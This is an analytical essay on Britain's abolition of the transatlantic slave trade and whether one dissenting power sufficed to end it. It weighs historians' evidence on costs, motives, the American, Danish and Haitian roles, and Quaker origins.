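# The abolition of the slave trade: can one dissenting power correct a moral wrong?

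## The question and the history behind it

The transatlantic slave trade took captive Africans to the Americas, largely for plantation labour, from the early sixteenth century until the 1860s. Merchants from Portugal, Brazil, Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United States took part, and by the end of the eighteenth century the British trade was the largest. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) puts the British share at 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies also produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising. Parliament nevertheless outlawed the British trade in 1807, and over the next sixty years Britain pressed, paid and forced other states to give up theirs, at a heavy cost to itself.

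After 1807, Britain went from being the slave trade's largest carrier to being its main opponent. It is an unusually clear case of a dissenting power, meaning a state (or another actor with comparable means) that turns against a practice its peers still accept. The end of the trade was also a moral correction, meaning a lasting change by which a widely accepted practice comes to be condemned and stopped. How much of that correction does Britain's turn explain? One well-placed power may be enough to correct a grave moral error. But this correction may have needed several independent centres of judgment, or it may have depended on quarrels within Britain.

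The people who lived off the trade accepted it. The historians Pearson and Richardson, in *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, read the private papers of merchants, captains and ships' surgeons and found no sign that any of them saw captives as anything but goods. In one Bristol merchant's papers from 1784 to 1793, the most common term for a cargo of slaves was "parcel". A 1781 digest of English insurance law put slaves in the same class of risk as cattle. In November of that year the master of the Zong, a Liverpool ship running out of provisions, threw 132 living captives overboard, assuming the insurance would cover the loss. The case reached the courts as a dispute over the insurance claim, and abolitionists protested that the crew should be tried for murder.

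The description of Britain as the "largest slave-trading nation" holds for one period only. Over the whole trade, Portuguese and Brazilian ships took on 5.85 million captives and British ships 3.26 million, according to estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, an online database that several American universities maintain. Eltis, in *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025), names the Portuguese as the leading slave traders, and *Iberian Dominance and the Intrusion of the Northern Europeans* treats the British lead as an interlude in the half-century before abolition. The 52 percent figure is also at the high end. Pearson and Richardson, working from the database, give Britain 40 percent for 1761 to 1807, against 32 percent for Portugal and Brazil and 17 percent for France. The two figures for Britain cover different years, which probably explains some of the gap. War and the uprising in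 Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, disrupted the French trade in the 1790s, which would raise everyone else's share in a period that starts in 1791.

The puzzle remains even if the lower figure is right. Drescher writes in *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* that British ships were still the principal carriers, and on the verge of a new expansion, when the abolitionists in Parliament began their final campaign in 1804. Britain had just acquired Trinidad, and the politician George Canning warned the House of Commons in 1802 that the island had almost as much undeveloped cane land as Jamaica, a colony that had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century.

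### The size of the trade

The database lists about 36,000 voyages, but a report of how many people went on board survives for only around 8,000 of them (SlaveVoyages, 2008). The compilers estimate the missing figures from the numbers landed, typical death rates for each part of the African coast, and the type of ship. They estimate that about 12.5 million people embarked and 10.7 million landed. Coverage of British voyages is especially good, at probably more than 95 percent.

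| Period | All carriers | Britain | Portugal and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1501–1600 | 278,000 | 2,000 | 154,000 |
| 1601–1700 | 1,876,000 | 428,000 | 1,011,000 |
| 1701–1725 | 1,089,000 | 411,000 | 474,000 |
| 1726–1750 | 1,472,000 | 554,000 | 537,000 |
| 1751–1775 | 1,925,000 | 832,000 | 529,000 |
| 1776–1800 | 2,009,000 | 749,000 | 673,000 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,877,000 | 284,000 | 1,161,000 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,771,000 | 0 | 1,300,000 |
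| 1851–1866 | 226,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

*People embarked in Africa, by the flag of the ship; SlaveVoyages estimates, rounded to the nearest thousand.*

The total in the table barely changes when Britain's figures fall to zero. Ships under other flags, especially Portuguese and Brazilian, replaced nearly all of the British trade, and the total collapsed only after 1850. The trade took some 3.9 million people from Africa after 1800, almost a third of all the people it ever took. The zeros for Britain slightly understate its part in the trade, since some British owners kept trading under Portuguese and Spanish papers after 1807.

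Britain's campaign helped to end the Atlantic slave trade, but other slave trades out of Africa continued. Estimates collected in Boston University's *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023) put the Saharan trade at 7.4 million people between 650 and 1900, with its peak in the nineteenth century. They put the trade from the Red Sea and East African coasts to Arabia, the Persian Gulf and India at between 3.3 and 4.0 million people from 800 to 1896.

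### The dates, and two things that ended

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1787 | Campaigners, most of them Quakers, form a committee in London to abolish the slave trade |
| 1791–1805 | Several motions for abolition fail in Parliament |
| 1806 | Parliament closes the slave trade to colonies that Britain has recently captured |
| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the British slave trade altogether |
| 1808 | The United States bans slave imports |
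| 1833 | Parliament votes to free the slaves in British colonies, after a transitional "apprenticeship" |
| 1838 | Parliament ends the apprenticeship and frees them at once |
| 1848 | France frees the slaves in its colonies |
| 1850 | Brazil begins to enforce its own ban on slave imports |
| 1862 | Britain and the United States agree by treaty that each other's warships may search suspected slave ships |
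| 1867 | The slave trade to Cuba, a Spanish colony, ends |
| 1886 | Slavery ends in Cuba |
| 1888 | Slavery ends in Brazil |

Popular accounts often confuse abolition, the legal ending of the slave trade, with emancipation, the legal freeing of people already enslaved. In the British Empire, emancipation came a generation after abolition. In Brazil, where SlaveVoyages dates the end of slavery to 1888, the gap was 38 years.

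Abolishing the slave trade did not reliably shrink slavery. Drescher compares the slave populations of the main plantation zones. In the British Caribbean, cut off from Africa, the number of slaves fell by 8 percent between 1817 and 1830, from 746,000 to 685,000. The United States had outlawed imports at almost the same time as Britain, but its slave population grew by natural increase from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860. A power that ends a trade therefore does not necessarily correct the larger wrong behind it. Kaufmann and Pape overlook Haiti, where slavery was gone by independence in 1804, when they call Britain the first state to emancipate its own slaves.

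### Origin, adoption and spread

The abolition of the slave trade went through three stages: origin, when an idea became a movement; adoption, when a state made the movement's aim its policy; and spread, when other states came to follow. A claim about "one power" can be true of one stage and false of another.

Kaufmann and Pape hold that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long seen slavery as immoral, and that a court case of 1772 freed any slave who set foot in Britain. Yet there was no significant support for acting against the trade before the early 1780s. SlaveVoyages gives a harsher account, in which Europeans who thought about the matter saw no moral difference between shipping captives and shipping textiles or wheat. If Kaufmann and Pape are right, people became willing in the 1780s to act on a belief that many already held, and an explanation of how the movement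 began has to account for that change.

Britain took about twenty years to adopt abolition. Drescher writes that between 1788 and 1807 it was among the most continually debated issues in Parliament, and that votes in the Commons were often very close. Abolition then took another sixty years to spread, while Britain ran its suppression campaign, a naval, legal and diplomatic effort against the slave trades of other nations.

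Anyone who claims that one power was enough from start to finish has to show it at every stage. If the British movement owed almost nothing to foreigners, then one country was enough to start British abolitionism, but that wouldn't explain how Brazil came to close its ports in 1850. And if British warships alone shut the Brazilian trade, the conviction that sent them there could still have originated in one country or several.

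The first adopter is a single state by definition, so it is trivially true that one power sufficed at the adoption stage. It is more useful to ask what happened inside that state to produce the decision.

### What would count as enough

Britain's turn against the slave trade was sufficient if it ensured that the trade would end, whether or not any other state independently came to condemn it. Other governments could still have had to act. Brazilian officials, for example, had to enforce Brazil's ban, but they might have done so out of fear, for money, or to be left in peace. This definition also assumes the circumstances in which Britain acted, including its command of the sea. A dissenting power with a weak navy might have held the same view of the trade and changed very little.

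Britain's turn against the slave trade was necessary if the trade would have continued without it, but that claim means little unless it specifies for how long. The trade ended in 1867. If it would otherwise have ended in 1900, and had continued at the 1826 to 1850 rate of about 70,000 people a year, the additional 33 years would have meant more than two million more captives.

Either claim could be true without the other. Britain could have been sufficient but not necessary, if the United States or France would have ended the trade a few decades later. It could have been necessary but not sufficient, if British pressure worked only in countries where a local movement was already pushing for abolition. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single power should care most about sufficiency. Necessity matters when considering what happens if that power never changes its position.

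An independent centre is a polity or movement that can reach a moral judgment, and act on it, without another's permission or prompting. Permission is easier to check than prompting. Britain could not forbid Denmark to ban its own slave trade, and the Danish ban took effect in 1803, before Britain's. A British congregation that petitioned Parliament did not need the government's permission to reach its view either, so a centre can exist inside a state, although the congregation had to act through lawmakers.

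It is harder to judge whether one country prompted another to act. Brazil was a sovereign state in 1850 and could have reached its own judgment about the trade, but it decided to enforce its ban under British coercion, and how far that decision was its own is disputed. Ideas also spread between countries. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic read and visited each other, and two movements that grew from one religious network are less independent than two that never heard of each other. Kaufmann and Pape, however, think the American influence on British abolitionists was very slight and confined to the beginning. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and counting the countries that banned the trade will overstate the number of independent centres.

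### Three answers

One answer is that a single power was enough, because once Britain turned against the trade, it had the ships, money and persistence to end it, even among states that had not changed their minds.

Another view is that the correction needed several independent centres of action. On this view, enslaved people in revolt, Haiti, reformers in other countries and governments with reasons of their own did what Britain could not have done for them, and British pressure succeeded only when combined with theirs.

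The remaining answer is that abolition came from divisions within Britain, not from Britain acting as "one power". On this view, a religious minority got its way because rival factions needed its support or the legitimacy it could lend them. A more united ruling class might have continued the slave trade.

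## The case that one well-placed power was enough

Britain gave up a profitable trade against its own interest. It then paid nearly all of the cost of ending the trade elsewhere, and succeeded even though the other maritime powers resisted. If all of this is true, it is hard to see what besides Britain was needed to correct the wrong.

Kaufmann and Pape provide most of the evidence for this position. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Under their definition, supporters of such an effort must justify it on moral grounds, it must leave the state's own citizens worse off on balance (in money, lives or security), and many or most of those citizens must know that it involves sacrifices. Its strongest supporters must also bear some of the burden, because Kaufmann and Pape think a group that pushed all of it onto others would have hijacked the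 state.

### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly from disease. They count sailors, soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions, and officials at the Sierra Leone court that ruled on captured slave ships. Popular accounts sometimes give far higher numbers. In *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a claim of 20,000 naval deaths and found a count of only 1,587 in the navy's West Africa Squadron between 1830 and 1865. The squadron was small before 1830, so its sailors probably account for less than half of the 5,000. The estimate is therefore right only if thousands died in the other groups.

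The economic cost was much larger relative to the size of the country. Kaufmann and Pape put it at 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss | Kind of cost | Percent of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | Public spending | 0.05 |
| Indemnity to slave owners | Public spending | 0.09 |
| Customs duties | Lost tax revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | Lost business | 0.55 |
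| Exports to the British West Indies | Lost business | 0.54 |
| Carrying sugar | Lost business | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | Lost business | 0.17 |
| Sugar | Higher prices for consumers | 0.24 |
| **Total as printed** | | **1.78** |

*Yearly average for 1808–1867; Kaufmann and Pape's estimates.*

The items add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the stated total. Exports to West Africa are listed at exactly 0.17, which suggests that Kaufmann and Pape left that line out. The omission may be a slip, or it may be deliberate, because much of what Britain sold in West Africa was used to buy slaves, and the line for the slave trade already includes supplies to slave traders. Either way, the total is between 1.8 and 2 percent.

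The composition of the total matters more than the discrepancy. Public spending makes up only 0.14 percentage points, and other sources give similar figures. Eltis estimates that Britain spent about £12 million on suppression between 1816 and 1865, or £240,000 a year. That is roughly 0.07 percent of national income in the early 1830s, which was around £355 million judging by the debt ratio that Kaufmann and Pape report, and the share fell as the economy grew. In 1833 Parliament voted a £20 million indemnity to compensate slave owners. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 percent of a year's GDP, or a little under 0.09 percent a year spread over sixty years.

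About three-quarters of the itemised cost is business that British firms lost. Estimates of that loss depend on how much business the firms are assumed to have done if Britain had never turned against the trade. They overstate the loss unless they allow for merchants who left the slave trade putting their ships and money to other uses.

The table also mixes the cost of abolition with the cost of emancipation. Emancipation accounts for all of the indemnity and a good part of the damage to the sugar colonies. Kaufmann and Pape report that Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850. In the first 35 years after abolition, output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. But the British colonies still exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until emancipation took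 effect in 1834, according to a 1988 review of books by Drescher and Eltis in The New York Review of Books. Much of the fall in Britain's share therefore probably came after 1834.

So giving up its own slave economy was expensive for Britain, but pressing other countries to give up their slave trades was fairly cheap in public money. Britain spent 0.05 percent of national income on ships, courts and diplomacy, well below the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Kaufmann and Pape compare the aid figure with Britain's full 1.78 percent, but that total is mostly lost business, while the aid figure counts only money handed over.

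The distinction also refutes a popular claim that the navy's operations cost more than Britain had earned from slaving. The historian Alan Lester traces the claim to a Sunday Times article and calls it untrue. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, the income Britain gave up from the slave trade is eleven times what it spent on suppression.

Britons knew they were paying for abolition. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned for an end to the slave trade and said they expected to lose exports to Africa as a result. In 1806, voters in Liverpool, the centre of the British slave trade, replaced a well-known parliamentary defender of the planters with a supporter of abolition. The indemnity shocked a Parliament preoccupied with saving money, and looked likely to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import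 duties protected British colonial sugar against cheaper sugar grown by slaves. The urban Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement paid these taxes and prices like everyone else.

There was a limit to what the public would bear, though. In 1846 Parliament removed the advantage for colonial sugar, which Kaufmann and Pape write led to dramatic increases in sugar production and the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. According to the New York Review article, British capital, credit, insurance and manufactured goods also made the illegal trade to those countries very profitable. British shoppers and bankers were therefore helping to fund the slave voyages that the British navy was trying to stop. The claim that Britain acted against its interest can still stand, but the sacrifice was partial.

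### The objection from interest

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, denied that abolition was a sacrifice. If he was right, one power might still have ended the trade, but for commercial reasons. Abolition would then be no evidence that a powerful state will correct a moral error while still profiting from it.

*Slavery and Industrialization* (Burnard, 2020) sets out the parts of the argument Williams made in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams held that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and that wealth from slavery was important to British society and politics. He then argued that the West Indian economy declined from 1783, when Britain lost its American colonies, or perhaps even from 1763. British industrialists wanted new export markets and came to see the planters, who depended on a protected market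 at home, as a nuisance. The colonies were also producing more sugar than the home market could absorb. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", Williams wrote, and he gave the same explanation for emancipation in 1833.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, attacked Williams's claim of decline with figures on overseas trade, a measure Williams had relied on. The value of Britain's trade with its West Indian colonies increased sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade peaked in 1803–1807, at 21 percent according to Kaufmann and Pape, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of African labour. Drescher concluded that abolition came when British slavery was at the height of its potential, and that a mobilised public had forced the government into an act of economic self-harm.

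Britain's strategists still treated the islands as valuable. In June 1805, while chasing a French fleet across the Atlantic, Nelson was "in a thousand fears for Jamaica", Britain's most productive and valuable Caribbean colony (Petley, 2015, *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition of the Slave Trade*).

Eltis extended the argument past 1807 in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, reviewed in the New York Review article. British sugar consumption rose by 80 percent between 1785 and 1805, and cotton imports quadrupled, even though real prices were rising. Slaves could produce both crops cheaply, and Britain's colonies had plenty of land left to plant. For the next sixty years, slave prices stayed low and stable on the African coast while they climbed in the Americas. A government that cared only about income would have let planters buy as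 many Africans as they wanted, and British consumers would have paid less for sugar, coffee and cotton. Eltis remarks that the navy's African squadron would have done more for national income by patrolling off Texas to protect an illegal slave trade from Cuba to the American South.

Most historians now side with Drescher on this point. Burnard, who is sympathetic to Williams, says the claim of decline has stood up to empirical work less well than any other part of the thesis. He cites an estimate that the whole plantation complex, including British trade with the United States, was worth perhaps 11 percent of Britain's GDP in the decade of abolition. He allows one exception, from the historian David Ryden, which is that a slump among the planters around 1805–1807 significantly affected the politics of the abolition vote. A slump of that length could help explain why the bill passed when it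 did, but not why Britain was still chasing other countries' slave ships in the 1850s.

The reviewer in the New York Review makes a better objection to Drescher, which is that neither he nor his supporters have explained why many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. The reviewer suggests that the troubles of old, small colonies such as Barbados may have shaped the public's view of the West Indies more than the booming frontier did. If so, some members of Parliament in 1807 may have thought they were giving up less than they were. Kaufmann and Pape reply to a general version of this objection by pointing out that opponents of abolition always publicised its costs energetically, and that disinterested politicians usually overestimated them.

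Other parts of Williams's account have lasted better. Burnard finds him persuasive on the period from 1688 to 1763, when all sections of British society supported the planters. Historians are also debating the link between slavery and industrialisation again, partly because a group of American historians treat slavery as central to the growth of capitalism, and Burnard, O'Shaughnessy and Sandy have collected new essays on Williams's theses in *"Capitalism and Slavery" Revisited*. Burnard himself doubts that plantation agriculture was decisive for Europe's growth. Eltis goes further in *Atlantic Cataclysm*, according to a summary by the campaigning site History Reclaimed, and argues that the Industrial Revolution would have happened with or without slavery. People defending Britain's record sometimes cite that conclusion alongside the high cost of suppression, but the two are in tension, because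 the less slavery contributed to the British economy, the less Britain gave up by ending it.

Eltis himself supplied a subtler economic explanation that still survives. By the late eighteenth century British employers had less need to force people to work, because workers wanted wages to buy things, including the sugar and tobacco that slaves grew. Forced labour began to look counterproductive as well as cruel. The New York Review article uses this explanation to rescue some of Williams's insights. It argues that a belief in free labour could unite employers and workers, who agreed on little else, in condemning slavery overseas. On this account, Britain's economy made slavery easier for Britons to condemn, even though abolition didn't pay. Abolition could still have been a real sacrifice, but this account suggests that a power with a different economy might not have made it.

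Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain's later campaign against the foreign slave trade was not meant to handicap other countries' planters as the 1807 abolition had handicapped its own. Britain began to press hard only in the late 1830s, they point out, when the main economic effect of cutting off slaves to Cuba and Brazil would have been more expensive sugar and coffee for British consumers. The West Indian planters would have gained, but by then they had no political influence. The naval bases that Britain acquired in West Africa were thousands of miles from its main trade routes and had almost no use except against slavers.

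Parliamentary votes support the same conclusion. At their peak, around 1850, the anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet, and critics tried to have them withdrawn. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, an analysis of the votes by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping the patrols. Politicians' principles are hard to distinguish from their fear of abolitionist voters in a voting record, but neither is a commercial motive.

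### Resistance from other states, and how far Britain prevailed

Realist theories of international relations, which treat states as rivals for power, imply that no state should take on a burden like ending the slave trade unless every important military power joins in and shares the cost equally. Neither condition held for Britain. After 1807, several states agreed in principle to end their slave trades, but Kaufmann and Pape write that Britain bore almost all of the costs and supplied nearly all of the ships.

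Other maritime powers suspected that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. The worst quarrel was with France. In 1831 France accepted a right of mutual search, which allowed each country's warships to stop and search the other's merchant ships. When the British navy used it, French newspapers and the public turned against the agreement, and in 1845 Britain had to suspend it. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the resulting bad relations with France pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia, and that this alliance led the Tsar to misjudge how Britain would react before the Crimean War. That is a long causal chain, and a crisis over Syria had already damaged relations between Britain and France in 1840. Britain also had war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and fought a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850.

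The resistance supports the case for one power because allies who have to be bribed or threatened are not exercising independent moral judgment, at least on that issue. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, a figure that depends on what happened in Brazil and Cuba.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of the British movement, Christopher Leslie Brown goes further and says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the most powerful state in the world, and every other government had to deal with it in some way. In Brown's account, Portugal, France and the Netherlands ended their slave trades under British diplomatic or military pressure, and without it they probably would not even have had domestic movements against the trade.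 Brown also dates the start of the British movement to a time when the slave trade was flourishing, which is further evidence against Williams.

Haiti is an exception to Brown's claim, since slavery had ended there before Britain abolished anything. The bigger problem is that "example or force" covers two different things. Britain's power could make a country stop without changing its government's mind, but people who followed Britain's example used some judgment of their own in deciding that Britain was right. It is also hard to imagine what evidence after 1807 could count against the claim, because every later government knew what Britain had done, so no later abolition could be entirely free of its example.

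Brown is generally cautious about this sort of reasoning. He thinks small differences can change history a great deal, and he says there is no way to know how events would have gone without a particular cause. That caution must also apply to a world without British pressure.

### Whether it helped to act alone

Kaufmann and Pape suggest that having so few willing partners may have helped Britain succeed. When several states share a moral project, each can compare its contribution with the others', and its critics start to ask whether it is contributing more than its share, which pushes contributions down. A state acting alone has no such comparison to make, and opposition from abroad can turn the cause into a matter of national pride. They think this eventually happened in Britain, where arguments about national prestige helped to defeat an 1850 motion to withdraw the African squadron.

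The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one country, and Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that they can't use the case they built their theory on to show that it applies elsewhere. They also give more weight to another reason for Britain's persistence, the power of abolitionist voters in close elections (part of what they call the "saintly logroll"). British governments spent decades trying to get other states to cooperate, so they evidently didn't see acting alone as an advantage. The argument works best as a reply to people who assume that a moral campaign needs a coalition before it can start.

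Kaufmann and Pape also warn that if one powerful state can run an expensive moral campaign without international agreement, it can do so whether or not its moral judgment is sound. They expect such campaigns to come from states in domestic upheaval and to be driven by concerns at home, and they caution that other societies may not welcome the next one.

The British abolitionists were right about the slave trade, but many of them opposed it for reasons that could have led them to other conclusions. They feared that God would punish England for its sins, and they knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. They wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers, a programme that Kaufmann and Pape liken to cultural imperialism. In 1841 the government backed an armed expedition up the Niger to "civilise" a region that slave traders used heavily. The expedition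 failed, and many people died. Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

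## The case that several independent centres were needed

The case for a single power rests mainly on what Britain did after 1807. By then, people outside Britain had been working against slavery and the slave trade for decades. Pennsylvania's Quakers had refused membership to slaveholders, the northern American states had begun to end slavery, Denmark had banned its slave trade, and rebels in Saint-Domingue had destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas. On this view, Britons learned much of their case against slavery from people abroad, took it up because of a quarrel with the Americans, and banned the slave trade only after others had weakened Britain's main rival. If so, Britain's power helps explain how abolition spread but doesn't explain why Britain wanted to spread it.

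*Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan, 2010) argues along these lines. It points out that Danes, Americans, Haitians and Britons knew what the others were doing and responded to it. It also argues that broader forces must have been at work, because four countries ended their slave trades within about ten years. The first point weakens the second. If the countries were responding to one another, one decision could have set off the rest, so the four don't count as separate pieces of evidence. For each country, it matters whether Britain influenced the decision and whether the decision influenced anyone else.

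### From Pennsylvania to London

People had objected to slavery long before the Quakers, but usually only to the enslavement of a particular group. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Brown gives the example of Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar who challenged the Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. In parts of West Africa, Islamic revival movements tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but accepted the enslavement of unbelievers. Brown calls the Quakers the first community to consistently question the moral basis of slaveholding.

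Quakers had owned slaves since they first settled in the Americas. In the 1680s and 1690s some began to object that slavery required violence, which Quakers rejected, and encouraged wealth and pride, which they distrusted. Quakers had no priesthood or official doctrine, so nobody could dismiss the objection as heresy, but they could still punish the objector. Benjamin Lay, an English-born Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, published an attack on slaveholding Quakers in 1737. The next year, at a Quaker meeting, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice, splashing the people near him. The Quakers disowned him, though by the 1770s they had adopted his position.

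Brown thinks location mattered as well as religion. In most of the northern colonies, slaves made up 5 to 10 percent of the population and did the same kinds of work as poor whites. Quakers there saw slavery at first hand, but could condemn it without threatening the whole economy. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, including some who objected to slavery, but they were soon silenced and no abolitionist tradition developed. This comparison supports the argument for several centres, because if a moral idea can only grow in certain conditions, a world with many different communities is more likely to have them somewhere. The conditions weren't enough by themselves, though. Brown agrees that slavery must have been a minor part of the economy in other societies that didn't produce abolitionists.

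English Quakers were happy to agree with the Americans, since few of them had slaves or slave ships to give up. But when the Americans asked them to lobby Parliament, wealthy London Quakers refused, because they did not want the controversy of attacking something so important to the empire. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, did more than anyone to take the argument beyond the Quakers. He sent pamphlets all over the colonies and England, and Brown told 80,000 Hours that they became the template for most antislavery writing over the next two decades.

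Kaufmann and Pape think that American influence was slight and soon over, but some of their own evidence suggests more. Benezet's *A Caution and Warning to Great Britain* (1767) reached few people, but one of them was John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, who borrowed from it for his *Thoughts on Slavery* (1774). The Methodists later became the largest religious group behind British abolition. Two American Quakers were also the first to petition Parliament against the trade, in 1783, though the Commons dismissed the petition. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson included both Benezet and Lay in the map of the movement's intellectual sources that he drew for his 1808 history.

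Kaufmann and Pape tested whether foreign activists changed British policy, and they make a good case that Americans had little to do with the decisions of 1807 and 1833. This is evidence about how abolition became policy. It is much weaker evidence about how the idea began, because a few well-placed readers can matter more than a large audience at that stage.

Britain may not have needed the Americans. Some Methodists and other evangelicals were already turning against slavery because planters kept missionaries away from slaves, and Brown thinks this might have led to an antislavery movement even without the Quakers. Britain also had Granville Sharp, a government clerk who tried almost single-handedly to have slaveholding in England declared illegal. Black people in Britain supplied the cases he fought. The 1772 case concerned James Somerset, who had escaped from his owner, and the former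 slave Olaudah Equiano told Sharp about the killings on the Zong.

### The quarrel over America

In *Moral Capital*, Brown tries to explain how people came to act on a belief that had previously had little effect on their behaviour. Slavery is easily recognised as wrong, but Britons gained so much from it that they found it easy to ignore the wrong. He argues that the American Revolution changed this by making slavery a political issue.

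When colonists resisted Parliament's taxes in the 1760s and 1770s, appealing to their rights as Britons achieved little, because the British constitution made Parliament sovereign. So they appealed to natural rights, which people have regardless of the law. Benezet and other Quakers asked why slaves didn't have those rights too. British writers asked the same question to show that the rebels were hypocrites who didn't want to pay their taxes. The Americans replied that there would be no slaves in America if British ships had not brought them.

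Neither government was proposing to free anyone, but as Brown explained to 80,000 Hours, the argument changed what slavery meant in politics. Most people had treated it as part of how the world worked, and now both sides were describing it as something particular people had chosen to do and deserved blame for. If supporting slavery was shameful, people could gain a reputation for virtue by opposing it. That reputation is the "moral capital" of Brown's title.

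Brown doubts that the philosophy of natural rights would eventually have produced abolition by itself, mainly because the idea was already centuries old and had never before led to a movement against slavery. Late Roman and medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature. Since writing the book, he has softened a little on the role of ideas and now gives more weight to two cultural changes of the later eighteenth century. People came to ridicule the old legal theory that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives, and they began to value strong emotion, which they had once tried to contain.

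Brown's argument supports one version of the case for several centres. While the empire was united, everyone with power gained from slavery and had little reason to bring it up. Once its elite split, each side wanted to expose the other's part in slavery. For this to work, the two sides only had to be rivals who could publish what they liked, and neither was an independent moral judge. Until 1776 they belonged to the same empire, so the quarrel is also evidence for the value of divisions inside one power.

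Kaufmann and Pape's findings are compatible with this account. They write that many Britons saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a punishment from God, and that this helps to explain why the movement became prominent in the 1780s. So even their explanation of its origin depends on the Americans winning the war, which a study of foreign campaigners would not pick up.

### The American and Danish bans

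American colonists from Massachusetts to Virginia were trying to restrict slave imports well before the Revolution. Morgan traces these efforts to the years after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. The colonists had some moral objections, but they also wanted control over who came to the colonies, and their slave populations were growing without imports. Morgan thinks the moral objections would have counted for far less without these other reasons.

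Vermont banned slavery in its constitution of 1777, Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and the other northern states followed by 1804. Britain prompted none of this, and was at war with the Americans when it began. Brown thinks Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution.

The federal ban on imports was also an American decision. The constitution drafted in 1787 prevented Congress from banning the trade before 1808, and many people took that year as a target. Congress passed the ban on 2 March 1807, about three weeks before the British act became law. There was little popular agitation for the ban, and most southern planters either favoured it or didn't mind it. Its effect on other countries was small. The United States was a minor carrier, and according to Kaufmann and Pape it did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slave traders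 from using its flag. But they credit independent French and American decisions with ending the roughly one-fifth of the trade that British efforts did not.

Denmark is harder to classify. In March 1792 its government banned the import of slaves into the Danish West Indies and their export from Danish forts on the African coast, starting in January 1803. Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister, was the main force behind the decision, although he was also the largest slave owner in the Danish islands and a shareholder in the slave-trading company. Morgan lists several motives. The trade mattered little to the Danish economy, the forts were costly, and officials hoped that plantations in Africa could supply sugar and cotton instead. Schimmelmann also claimed that births on his estates nearly made up for deaths, so he rarely had to buy Africans. Perhaps most importantly, the government was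 sure that Britain and France would soon abolish their trades and then pressure smaller countries. It wanted to act first and avoid a clash at sea.

A list of dates would therefore make Denmark look more independent than it was. The Danes were responding to what they expected Britain and France to do, and they were wrong. When the ban took effect in 1803, Britain was still trading in slaves and France had just restored its own trade. Denmark went ahead anyway, which suggests its other reasons had some weight, although ten years' notice may also have made the ban easier to accept. Morgan doesn't credit the Danish ban with changing any other country's policy.

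### Haiti and resistance by the enslaved

The rebels of Saint-Domingue decided for themselves that slavery was wrong. They rose in 1791, outlasted a British invasion, defeated an army that Napoleon sent to restore slavery, and declared Haiti independent in 1804.

Haiti's effect on British abolition changed several times. At first, abolitionists could argue that the rebels had proved their humanity, and that huge recent imports of Africans had caused the revolt. Morgan thinks these arguments helped win a Commons vote for gradual abolition in 1792. Then news of massacres and economic ruin turned opinion against the abolitionists. In 1795–96 Britain sent its largest overseas expedition yet to the Caribbean. The expedition saved the British islands but failed in Saint-Domingue, with terrible losses.

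Haitian independence made abolition look more urgent and less risky. It was a warning to any colony that kept importing Africans. It also removed much of the fear that France would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, because France had lost its best colony and, by 1807, most of its navy. The London *Times*, which had been proslavery, changed sides. The Haitians weakened one of the best practical arguments for keeping the slave trade, though they did not persuade Britain that it was wrong.

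The revolution also made slavery more profitable elsewhere. With Saint-Domingue's plantations in ruins, prices rose, and planters from Cuba to Brazil wanted more Africans. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in December 1803, expecting demand from Louisiana, which Napoleon had sold to the United States after his defeat in Saint-Domingue. This angered the rest of the country, and Morgan thinks the anger strengthened the case for the federal ban.

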